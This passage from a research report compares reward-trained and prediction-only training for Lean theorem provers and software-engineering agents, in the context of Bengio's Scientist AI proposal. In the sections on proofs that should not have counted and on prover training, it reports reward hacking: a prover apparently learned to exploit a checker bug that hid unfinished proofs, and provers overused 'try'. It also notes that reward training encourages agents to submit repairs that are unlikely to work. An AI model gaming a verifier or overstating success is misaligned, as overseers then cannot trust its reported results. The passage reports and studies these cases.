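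They did test adding rewards as the last stage of training, using GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), neither of which trains only by prediction. DPO uses recorded pairs of better and worse answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | Average proof length | Average uses of "try" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
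| Expert iteration only | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.5 |
| Then GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.2 |
| Then DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.9 |
| Then DPO with a length penalty | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.1 |

GRPO's advantage fell from 3.0 points to 0.4, a difference of one problem. The models trained with GRPO and plain DPO also overused "try", a Lean command that runs a tactic and continues even if the tactic fails. Lin and colleagues relate this to reward hacking. Lean still accepted the proofs, but the overuse made them longer and slower to check.

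The length penalty removed the habit, but the advantage at 3,200 attempts was still only 0.4 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that rewards made the model's attempts less varied, which would explain why extra attempts helped it less. Yue and colleagues found a stronger effect in ordinary mathematics, where the base models overtook the reward-trained ones given enough attempts.

At 3,200 attempts, training with rewards helped DeepSeek's prover solve about four more miniF2F problems and Goedel-Prover solve one more. The difference between these results is too small to count as a real disagreement. Both projects found a modest gain that a developer could largely match with more attempts, more theorems or better search.

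### Provers that reason at length

The provers in those comparisons wrote short proofs. DeepSeek's had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which left little room for the long chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed under reward training. In 2025, developers began training provers to reason at length before writing a proof, and scores rose sharply.

The table shows miniF2F scores, with the number of attempts in brackets. The later provers' scores come from a corrected version of the test, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

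| Prover | Training | Prediction-only? | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | Text prediction | Strict sense | 29.7% (128) | 42.2% (6,400) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before rewards | Imitation, expert iteration | Broad sense | 48.2% (32) | 57.4% (102,400) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, final | The same, then rewards | No | 50.0% (32) | 60.2% (102,400) |
| Goedel-Prover | Expert iteration, started with a reward-trained prover's proofs | Broad sense | 57.6% (32) | 64.7% (25,600) |
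| Self-play Theorem Prover | Expert iteration on theorems it invents | Broad sense | 61.2% (128) | 67.6% (25,600) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72 billion parameters | Imitation, then rewards | No | 68.9% (32) | 80.7% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | Expert iteration, then rewards | No | 82.4% (32) | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Kimina-Prover, 70 billion | Imitation, then rewards | No | 84.0% (32) | 87.7% (1,024) |
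| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | Imitation, then rewards | No | 88.1% (32) | 92.2% (8,192) |

The best broad-sense prover in the table scores more than 20 points below the best reward-trained one. We can't attribute the whole difference to rewards, because the later provers are also mostly larger, learned from better data, and write long chains of thought.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much the chain of thought contributes. Its largest model can either reason first or write the proof directly. Reasoning first helped more when the model had more attempts. It raised the miniF2F score from 59.5% to 61.9% with one attempt, and from 78.3% to 88.9% with 8,192.

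When the model reasoned first, each attempt took about nine times as many tokens, but the model solved more problems with fewer tokens overall. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning used about 216,000 tokens per problem and solved 82.4% of the test problems, while 8,192 attempts without it used about 6.2 million tokens per problem and solved 78.3%. Both modes belong to the same final model, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of rewards. It does suggest that a prover trained only to predict would need a good source of long reasoning, and so far the main source has been reward-trained models.

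Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek had the general model DeepSeek-V3 split hard theorems into lemmas, which a 7-billion-parameter prover then proved one by one. They joined the lemma proofs into full proofs, added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and used several hundred of these examples to prepare the large model for reward training.

That preparatory stage, which divided theorems into lemmas and imitated accepted proofs, came surprisingly close to matching the final reward-trained model. During it, the small prover and DeepSeek-V3 together solved 220 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's validation half. The finished 671-billion-parameter prover then solved two of the other 24, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. However, the small prover had improved by expert iteration on these same problems, so the 220 doesn't measure performance on unseen ones. DeepSeek-V3 had also had some reward training.

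### Learning to repair a failed proof

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that their prover's pass@1 kept rising during reward training while its pass@32 levelled off, much as in the first Goedel-Prover. The prover wasn't independent of rewards even before this stage, because its imitation training had relied on proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was itself trained with rewards.

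But pass@32 also kept rising when the prover could correct itself, meaning that the model received Lean's error messages and had two chances to revise its proof. Lin and colleagues think this is because the imitation data contained few good examples of corrections, which left more for the model to learn from rewards.

Revising failed proofs using Lean's error messages raised the 32-billion-parameter model's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4% with 32 attempts. With up to five revisions and a higher limit on text length, the score reached 92.7%, slightly above the model's score with 8,192 attempts and no correction. Removing the error messages lowered the scores significantly, so the model was using the feedback and not just trying again.

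A developer could also collect successful corrections by expert iteration and train a model to imitate them. The experiment shows that rewards helped where recorded examples were scarce, but not whether imitating a larger set of successful corrections would have helped as much.

Lin and colleagues also limited the loss of variety with a method that takes little compute. After each stage, they averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from. The right mixture raised pass@32 but somewhat lowered pass@1.

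### Learning while working on one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned through reinforcement learning, so it isn't prediction-only in either sense. It could also keep learning while it worked on a single hard problem, by practising on variations of that problem, as Ren and colleagues explain.

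Suppose the problem is to find every function with a certain property. A variation might be to find only the linear ones, or to prove that no functions work other than those given. If the prover solves the original once in a million attempts, it will almost never get a reward, but if it solves a variation once in twenty, it gets a reward often enough to learn which steps are useful for problems of this kind.

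The later Kimina-Prover used a similar method and reached 92.2% on miniF2F, compared with 87.7% from 1,024 ordinary attempts. Lin and colleagues list the amount of computation used for the higher score as unknown, so part of the gain may come from more computation.

A theorem prover can practise on easier versions of a problem without rewards. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on lemmas by expert iteration, and they say this use of lemmas follows the same principle as AlphaProof's variations. A fair comparison would give expert iteration and reinforcement learning the same variations and computation.

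### General models in a scaffold

Many of the best recent results come from systems built without training a new prover. In these systems, a scaffold prompts a general language model for a plan, uses that model or an existing prover to fill in the steps, and feeds back Lean's errors until the proof is complete. The usual test is PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam Competition for North American undergraduates.

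Every row of this table except the last comes from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

| System | Prediction-only? | Budget per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | Broad sense | 512 attempts | 7 |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | Broad sense | 3,200 attempts | 8 |
| GPT-5 with Lean | No | 10 tool calls | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | No | 1,024 attempts | 47 |
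| Goedel-Prover-V2 | No | 184 attempts | 86 |
| Hilbert | No | 1,840 attempts on average | 462 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | No | 10 days on an H20 processor | 581 |
| Aleph, January 2026 | Not known to be | $68 on average | 668 |
| Aleph, August 2026 | Not known to be | $74 on average | 672 |

Hilbert, a 2025 system from Apple, uses informal reasoning to break a theorem into smaller ones and repeats the process on any it can't prove. Even simple scaffolds do well. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) reports that its best arrangement of general models found 213 proofs, far more than the specialised Goedel-Prover-V2 had found a few months earlier.

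These results depend heavily on budget. GPT-5 solved 28 problems when limited to ten tool calls. Aleph, from the company Logical Intelligence, solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400, and 668 with $1,400.

A prediction-only system could use a scaffold too, but developers had already trained the models inside these scaffolds with rewards, including on mathematics and code. The open-source Numina-Lean-Agent is typical. When its developers announced it on the forum Lean Zulip (2026), the mathematician Patrick Massot asked what "open source" meant for a system that relies on Claude, Gemini or GPT.

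These systems therefore show that a developer doesn't need a specialist prover trained with rewards, but not that rewards are unnecessary. Testing that would require running a model trained only by prediction, or by expert iteration, in the same scaffold with the same budget.

Other leading systems combine several methods, so it is equally hard to isolate the effect of rewards. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Harmonic's Aristotle as a fine-tuned proof-search model with tree search and a separate informal reasoning process. Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to use tools such as Lean during training, and it solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam Competition. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

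### Tests that no longer separate the methods

PutnamBench is now saturated. Logical Intelligence reports in *Aleph prover* that its system solved all 672 problems in August 2026, taking about six hours on each. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four more systems that reported full scores by the end of September, including one built on DeepSeek V4. In early 2025, Goedel-Prover led the benchmark with seven problems solved.

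MiniF2F is close to saturation too, since several systems had passed 92% by the summer of 2025. A full score on either test no longer shows which training method is better. The compute used per proof, or the share of problems solved in one attempt, could still distinguish the methods. Problems from old competitions are also a weaker test because their solutions are widely available and may have been in a model's training data.

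The 2025 Putnam problems were new when the systems attempted them. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. But 12 problems are too few to compare training methods, especially when all the leading systems solve 11 or 12.

Newer benchmarks are harder. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard collects difficult problems that usually have a known informal solution, and its organisers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of them at launch. AxiomProver leads it with 264 problems solved. ProofBench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, models get up to 40 turns per ProofBench problem and can search Lean's library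 and run code.

Some systems now take on projects much larger than benchmark problems. Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the sphere-packing proofs that won a Fields Medal. It built on a detailed plan people had prepared for the eight-dimensional proof, and worked from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one. Projects of this size could again reveal a difference between provers trained with and without rewards, but they are too few and too varied for a controlled comparison.

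### Proofs that should not have counted

Exact checking works only if the software around the kernel reports the kernel's result correctly. Ren and colleagues found that their small prover solved 13 PutnamBench problems that their large one missed, often with an unusual technique involving cardinal numbers. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

Lean users suspected a different explanation. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as concerned that the PutnamBench proofs contained a hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which DeepSeek's checking software had failed to report. Jason Rute said on Lean Zulip (2025) that the cardinal-number technique was a way to trigger this bug. If so, the model had learned to exploit a faulty checker.

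Expert iteration is just as vulnerable to a faulty checker as training with rewards is, and DeepSeek's small prover had learned from both. The remedy is a stricter check. For example, the audit tool *ProofGate* inspects which axioms each proof depends on, looks for banned tactics, and tries to prove the opposite of the original statement.

A wrong statement is harder to catch, because its proof may still be valid. One miniF2F problem contained a mistake that made its assumptions contradictory, and anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. According to a discussion on Lean Zulip, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "proved" the problem by using the contradiction. Logical Intelligence mentioned 15 counterexamples when it announced Aleph's earlier PutnamBench result, which suggests that some of that benchmark's statements were wrong too.

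### What carries over from formal proof

Programs with tests are the closest thing to proofs, because a computer can run the tests with little computation and as often as needed. Unlike a proof, which covers every case, a test suite covers only the cases someone thought of. A function that sorts twenty test lists correctly may still fail on a list with repeated entries. The results from Lean are therefore most relevant to short programs with thorough tests.

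Rewards added little to two theorem provers that could check every attempt exactly. That doesn't show how much rewards would add in open-ended science, planning or writing, which have no exact checker. Developers in these fields have to rely on experiments, human opinion or another model, which are slower or less accurate, so both expert iteration and reward training would have to learn from judgments that are sometimes wrong.

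Translating such questions into Lean shifts the difficulty to getting the translation right. For example, a − b + b always equals a in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A careless translation can therefore turn a true statement into a false one. Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of the statements that provers had failed to prove, and more than 80% were wrong translations. Their improved translation model produced acceptable versions of 228 out of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier model.

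Correct translations of the same statement can differ in how hard they are to prove. The first Goedel-Prover proved a statement about an even function in 14 of 16 attempts when the translation wrote out the condition f(−x) = f(x), but in none of 16 when the translation defined a name for that condition and used the name instead.

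## Why might a predictor fail at long tasks even if each step is good?

A theorem prover can undo a bad step, but an agent that edits a live database or sends emails often can't. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which the chance of success falls to one half |
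|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

This is called compounding error. The calculation assumes that mistakes are never repaired. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Recovering from mistakes is therefore a large part of long-task skill, but records of good work may contain few examples of it.

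### Mistakes that the teacher never made

The simplest way to train an agent by prediction alone is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Suppose the expert is a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the model drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation the records don't cover, so it's more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from the recorded situations.

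Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss from a predictor's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this worst case can occur in an environment with only three states. For example, suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert at each step and gets nothing right once it does. On average, it gets 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

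DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues published in 2011, collects the missing records. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model trains on those answers. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a loss of two steps' work, the average loss in the example falls to about 0.2 steps for the shorter task and 0.4 for the longer one. If some mistakes can't be undone, the loss can still grow with the square of the task's length.

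Every DAgger update raises the probability of an expert's action, and nothing scores the model's attempts. The method would meet the strict definition of prediction-only training if its dataset didn't grow as the model acts. A more serious limit in practice is that it needs an expert who already knows how to do the task and is available throughout training.

### When log loss stops errors from growing

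Foster, Block and Misra found that behaviour cloning can do much better than the classical result suggests if it uses log loss. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the total reward for a task lies between 0 and R. With n demonstrations and N candidate models, one of which matches the expert, the trained model's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

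8R ln(2N/δ) / n,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear. If R is 1, N is a million and δ is 5%, then 14,000 demonstrations are enough to bring the model within one percentage point of the expert's success rate, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

This is consistent with the table above because the success rate per step rises as demonstrations get longer and give the model more steps to learn from. Suppose a model's error rate per step is 50 divided by the number of recorded steps. A thousand demonstrations of 100 steps each give an error rate of 0.05% per step, or about a 5% chance of a mistake somewhere in a 100-step task. A thousand demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give an error rate of 0.005% per step, which is again about a 5% chance of a mistake over a 1,000-step task.

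Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. As the tasks got longer, the gap between model and expert stayed the same or shrank slightly. The experts had learned by reinforcement learning, so these tests, like distillation from R1, show only that prediction can copy a skill. Results for text generation also depended little on length, though they were less clear.

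Language-model agents meet some of the theorem's conditions. They use the same parameters at every step, which the result needs if the length is to drop out, and a task that an agent either passes or fails has a bounded reward. Other conditions are harder to meet:

- The expert must be consistent. Different people do the same job in different ways, and with a varied expert, halving the gap takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If a task gives credit at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case DAgger's corrections don't help.
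- The set of candidate models must include one that matches the expert. That is doubtful when the expert relied on a phone call or a memory that the record leaves out.
- There must be enough demonstrations for the size of the model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and the formula would then ask for about nine trillion demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity can give lower numbers, but the theorem is more useful for showing how errors scale than for predicting how well a particular agent will do.

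### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Missing information causes a second fault, which more data doesn't fix. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training records come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. A model trained on these records without the expert's knowledge can only pick a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that its box contains the prize, because the opened box always did in the records, even though the correct probability is still one half.

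The same thing could happen in software work. Suppose engineers usually open the faulty file first because a colleague told them where the fault was. If a model trained to predict their actions opens a file at random, it will then overestimate the probability that the fault is there.

The cure is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. Ordinary prediction uses

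P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the evidence that comes from an informed expert having chosen a. When the model chose a without knowing θ, that factor must go, which leaves

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where "do" marks an action that someone set from outside. The model can then learn from what its action led to, but not from the fact that it took the action.

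Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before playing, a model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. The following table, calculated from these figures, shows the probability it gives a machine after playing it once.

| Treatment of the model's own choice | After no payout | After a payout |
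|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 33% | 82% |
| As an intervention | 8% | 43% |

Under the first rule, a machine looks better after it fails to pay. A model using that rule settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-play runs. With the second rule, the model played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten plays of each run.

A developer can teach a model the second rule by letting it act and training it with log loss to predict what the expert would have done next. This resembles DAgger, but a model that copied the expert perfectly in every situation would gain little from DAgger, whereas the fault here remains however large the model and its dataset are. Ortega and colleagues considered learning the second rule from recordings alone an open problem. Reward training avoids the problem because the model acts without the expert's private knowledge and is scored on the result.

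The fault disappears when the record contains everything the expert knew. Training on records that include the reasons for each action, such as an engineer's notes, should therefore produce better agents than training on lists of commands alone.

### Asking for a successful outcome

Imitation copies poor work as readily as good work. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, is meant to avoid this by labelling each recorded action with the total reward that followed. The model learns, with log loss, to predict the action from the situation and that total. To use the model, we set a high total and take the action it predicts. *RvS* (2021) describes a more general version in which the label can also be a goal that the agent reached. The training is strictly prediction-only.

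Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that predicting actions from a requested total reward gives the best possible policy if actions have fixed results, the records include that total, and it is the highest achievable. Checking a proof meets the first condition because the same proof always gets the same verdict. Many long tasks don't meet it because other people and systems affect what happens.

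When the same action can lead to different results, the method can favor actions that succeed only by luck. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Only the second action can earn 1, so a model asked for a total of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1 instead of 0.9.

Asking for 0.9 would fix that case, but some cases have no fix. Suppose a good action appears in 10% of the records and succeeds 90% of the time, while a bad one appears in the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. Each action's successes make up 9% of all records, so a model asked for success picks each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

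The method also can't generally join the best parts of different records, a skill researchers call stitching. Suppose two software projects pass through the same midpoint. One earns 50 points before it and 10 after, and the other earns 20 and then 40. The best combination earns 90, but both records total 60, so the data contains no example of what to do when someone asks for 90.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the model's target at each step to the highest total that any record achieved from that point on. At the midpoint, the target would be 40, so the model would follow the second project. At the start, both records total 60, so the model picks either first half and averages 75 points. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best combination in the data. The simple version doesn't solve the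 problem of luck, because the highest recorded total in the gambling example is still 1.

High totals can also be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the results of actions aren't random, and the number of records a predictor needs grows as 10 to the power of half the task's length. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion records. Dynamic programming, the standard reinforcement learning technique, works out the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it, so it needs only records of the individual steps.

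### Bengio's proposal, tested against these faults

Rob Wiblin asked Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview whether Scientist AI would be incompetent in practice, like earlier models that knew a lot but struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio answered that it could learn from trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, what it observed and what followed. The records could come from any agent, including people, and could also cover events no agent caused. The system would then choose the action most likely to achieve the goal. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, which learns how the world responds to actions and uses that to choose them.

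The proposal handles luck well. Decision Transformer predicts which action came before success, while Bengio's system would estimate how likely success is after each action. In the example with the rare good action, Bengio's system would estimate 90% and 10%, so it would choose correctly however rare the good action is, provided there are enough records of both actions to make the estimates.

Bengio and colleagues also address the problem of false evidence. Citing Ortega's work, they have the Predictor treat its published forecasts as interventions, and an agent would need to treat all its actions the same way. The remaining difficulty is working out what the recorded experts knew. In the box example, the records fit an expert who knew where the prize was, but they fit equally well a world in which a prize appears in whichever box someone opens. A random choice would succeed 50% of the time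 under the first explanation and 100% under the second. Records of people who guessed, and lost half the time, would rule out the second. Using records from many kinds of agent is therefore an advantage, especially if the records include what each agent knew.

Stitching depends on what the scaffold has the Predictor estimate. If it estimates how often agents succeeded after a given action, the result depends on what those agents did next. In the software example, the stronger first half would look no better than the weaker one. To combine parts of different records, the scaffold would have to get a prediction of each step's likely result and search for a good sequence of steps. That search can take a lot of computation, since five options at each of ten steps make nearly ten million sequences. It would also tend to pick plans whose chances of success the Predictor overestimates, as best-of-N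 selection does with answers.

Compounding error is the hardest fault for the proposal to overcome. Records from less skilled agents should help, because they contain mistakes and recoveries that an expert's records lack. Replanning after every real observation would also stop errors in the predicted future from building up. But the system's own habits will still lead it into situations that nobody recorded. Under consequence invariance, what happens there can enter the data only for a later training run, while a reward-trained model practises in such situations throughout training.

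Bengio would also have the system estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent built this way could stop and ask for help, which is safer than guessing. But if it stopped at 1% of steps, it would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks without help, even if it never made a mistake.

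## What do software and computer-use agents achieve with and without reward training?

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from software engineering, where an agent can work for dozens of steps and automated tests can still check the result. Researchers usually test agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent reads a description of the problem, searches the project's files, edits them and runs commands. The agent succeeds if the changed program passes tests of both the repair and features that already worked.

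Nearly all of these studies start from a model already trained to follow instructions, often partly with rewards. When researchers turn such a model into an agent by imitation, only the agent training relies purely on prediction.

### One model, trained both ways

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of training to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model first attempted 7,249 software tasks ten times each. The researchers kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests and trained the model to imitate them. This stage is one round of expert iteration, so it is prediction-only in the broad sense. They then used reinforcement learning for more than 100 iterations, with a reward for passing the tests and a penalty for taking too many steps.

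| Training so far | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, ten attempts | Newer tasks, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.6% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| First stage of rewards | 35.7% | 54.6% | 31.2% |
| Second stage, with longer runs | 39.0% | 58.4% | 31.7% |

After reward training, the model solved more problems in one attempt than the imitation-trained model it started from solved in ten. When both had ten attempts, the imitation-trained model was still 15 points behind. Ten attempts may be too few for it to catch up, as base models often did in mathematics when they had enough attempts.

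The comparison is tilted in favour of reward training, because the imitation stage was only a warm-up. It trained the starting model for one pass on its own successful runs, which was meant to fix its frequent badly formatted commands. Reward training then used 3,000 fresh attempts in each iteration of its first stage. Golubev and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds of imitation with the same number of attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewards from that of more practice.

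They did find that failed attempts were useful in one way. Very long runs often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and discarding those runs from training removes the penalty for looping, which can then become more common. They also found that right-or-wrong rewards encourage the agent to submit a repair even when it's unlikely to work, whereas an agent in real use should sometimes admit that it has no solution.

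### Agents that copy stronger agents

Imitation can work much better when the recorded runs come from a stronger model. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 practice tasks and used them to train agents by imitation. *SWE-smith* (2025) expanded this to 50,000 tasks, again using only imitation. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) instead describes an agent trained from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone.

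DeepSWE solved 42.2% of the test problems in one attempt, and the SWE-smith agent solved 40.2%. These similar scores don't show that the two methods work equally well, because the agents had different starting models, practice tasks and scaffolds. Only the SWE-smith agent had a stronger model to copy, while DeepSWE's starting model had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Scores also vary across these studies for the same model. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored between 6.2% and 14.3%.

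Later agents trained by imitation did much better. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports 52.6% for an agent trained from Qwen3-32B, the same model that DeepSWE started from. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports 64.0% for an agent called Scale-SWE, which started from a different Qwen3 model.

The most useful comparison comes from *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model by imitation and then with rewards on similar tasks. The model imitated about 12,600 successful runs, selected from attempts at the practice tasks by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. The selection left out tasks that the stronger models always or never solved.

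| Agent | Starting model | Agent training | Prediction-only at this stage? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Strict sense | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Strict sense | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master, first stage | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Strict sense | 6.2% | 57.8% |
| SWE-Master, final | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation, then rewards | No | 6.2% | 61.4% |
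| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Rewards | No | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-32B | Imitation | Strict sense | not given | 52.6% |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Imitation | Strict sense | 22.0% | 64.0% |

Reward training raised SWE-Master's score by 3.6 points, or 18 problems. It raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter version by 5.8 points, from 27.6% to 33.4%. Agents trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by imitation alone score anywhere from 20.6% to 57.8%, so the choice of teacher, tasks and scaffold mattered far more than the final reward stage.

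Reward training added 18.5 points in Golubev's experiment, where the imitation stage was weak, and much less in SWE-Master, where that stage was strong. Theorem provers showed a similar pattern. But as with distillation in mathematics, the good runs used for imitation came from stronger models of a kind that developers usually train with rewards.

Among other things, SWE-Master had to learn from rewards when to stop. Early in reward training, about 20% of runs reached a limit on time or length without submitting anything, because the agent kept writing and revising tests. About a quarter of those unfinished runs already contained a correct repair. To keep training from collapsing, Song and colleagues had to submit these repairs automatically and give them half the usual reward.

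They also built a judge that resembles Bengio's Predictor in one respect. It reads a proposed repair and predicts the test results without running the program. It learned by imitation, from recorded test results and another model's explanations of them. With eight attempts per problem, picking the repair with the best predicted result raised the final agent's score from 61.4% to 70.8%. A perfect judge would have raised it to 76.2%, so this one captured almost two-thirds of the possible gain. It did so despite making many mistakes, with an accuracy of 77.6% according to the paper's text or 71.6% according to its table.

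### A large agent trained only to predict

Nvidia has built the nearest thing to a large prediction-only agent. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) started from Nemotron 3.5 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters. They continued its prediction training on 280 billion tokens, mostly records of software work such as whole projects and proposed changes. A tenth of the data came from a collection of over a million agent runs covering programming, web search and other tool use. They then trained the model to imitate a separate set of higher-quality runs.

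No stage of this process scored the model's own attempts, so it is prediction-only in the strict sense. The table also shows another prediction-only version, which went straight to the final imitation stage.

| Test | Final imitation stage only | With the extra prediction training first |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE benchmark, long software tasks | 11.7% | 15.7% |
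| BrowseComp, web research | 61.8% | 64.8% |

The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to the DeepSWE agent. Its tasks are longer than most, and its creators wrote them from scratch, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. A model trained only by prediction can therefore repair most ordinary software faults and still fail about five in six of these longer tasks. We don't know whether rewards would fix this, because Singhal and colleagues don't report a reward-trained copy of the same model. They found reinforcement learning too expensive at this size, and with a smaller model they struggled to get clear gains from it after strong imitation training.

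The experiment also isn't independent of rewards, since its recorded agent runs came from teacher models. Tests with the smaller model suggest that most of the improvement came from these runs. Extra training on records of software work alone raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 59.7% to only 60.5%, and adding the agent runs raised it to 63.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

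Another test by Singhal and colleagues is relevant to Bengio's plan for agents, in which the system learns what follows each action. A recorded run contains the agent's commands and the computer's responses, and they normally trained the model to predict only what the agent wrote. When they also trained it to predict the responses, its later score on SWE-bench Verified was 27.5% instead of 37.8%. They suggest that predicting long, messy outputs takes capacity away from learning what to do.

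The agent still chose its actions by imitation and, unlike Bengio's scaffold, could not use predictions of their consequences. The result is therefore more a warning about lost performance than a test of Bengio's design.

The imitation-trained agents' scores also depended on the scaffold they ran in. After a shorter imitation stage, Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold, but between 48.4% and 59.8% in five others. Extra prediction training, which included runs from more than ten scaffolds, raised the average in those five from 54.8% to 63.3%. More varied records seem to make imitation less brittle, as they did in mathematics.

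### Learning from screen recordings

Software agents usually work through typed commands. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, which instead predicts the next key press or mouse movement from what is on the screen. FDM-1 is more likely than these agents to be free of reward training, because it learned from recordings of people using computers and didn't start from a language model.

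Most recordings show the screen but not which keys the person pressed, so the company trained a second model on 40,000 hours of labelled recordings to infer the missing actions. If a "K" appears in a document, for example, the person probably pressed the K key. That model then labelled an 11-million-hour collection, and the company trained FDM-1 on part of it.

In the company's demonstrations, FDM-1 made a gear in a 3D design program and found a fault in a mock banking app. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a car around a block in San Francisco. In the company's internal tests, performance improved with more data on tasks such as typing, clicking on targets and 3D design. But the company reports no score on a public benchmark, no comparison with a reward-trained agent and no success rate for work that takes hours.

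Screen recordings also leave out most of what the person knew, and a larger collection wouldn't fill that gap.

### Carrying out a plan

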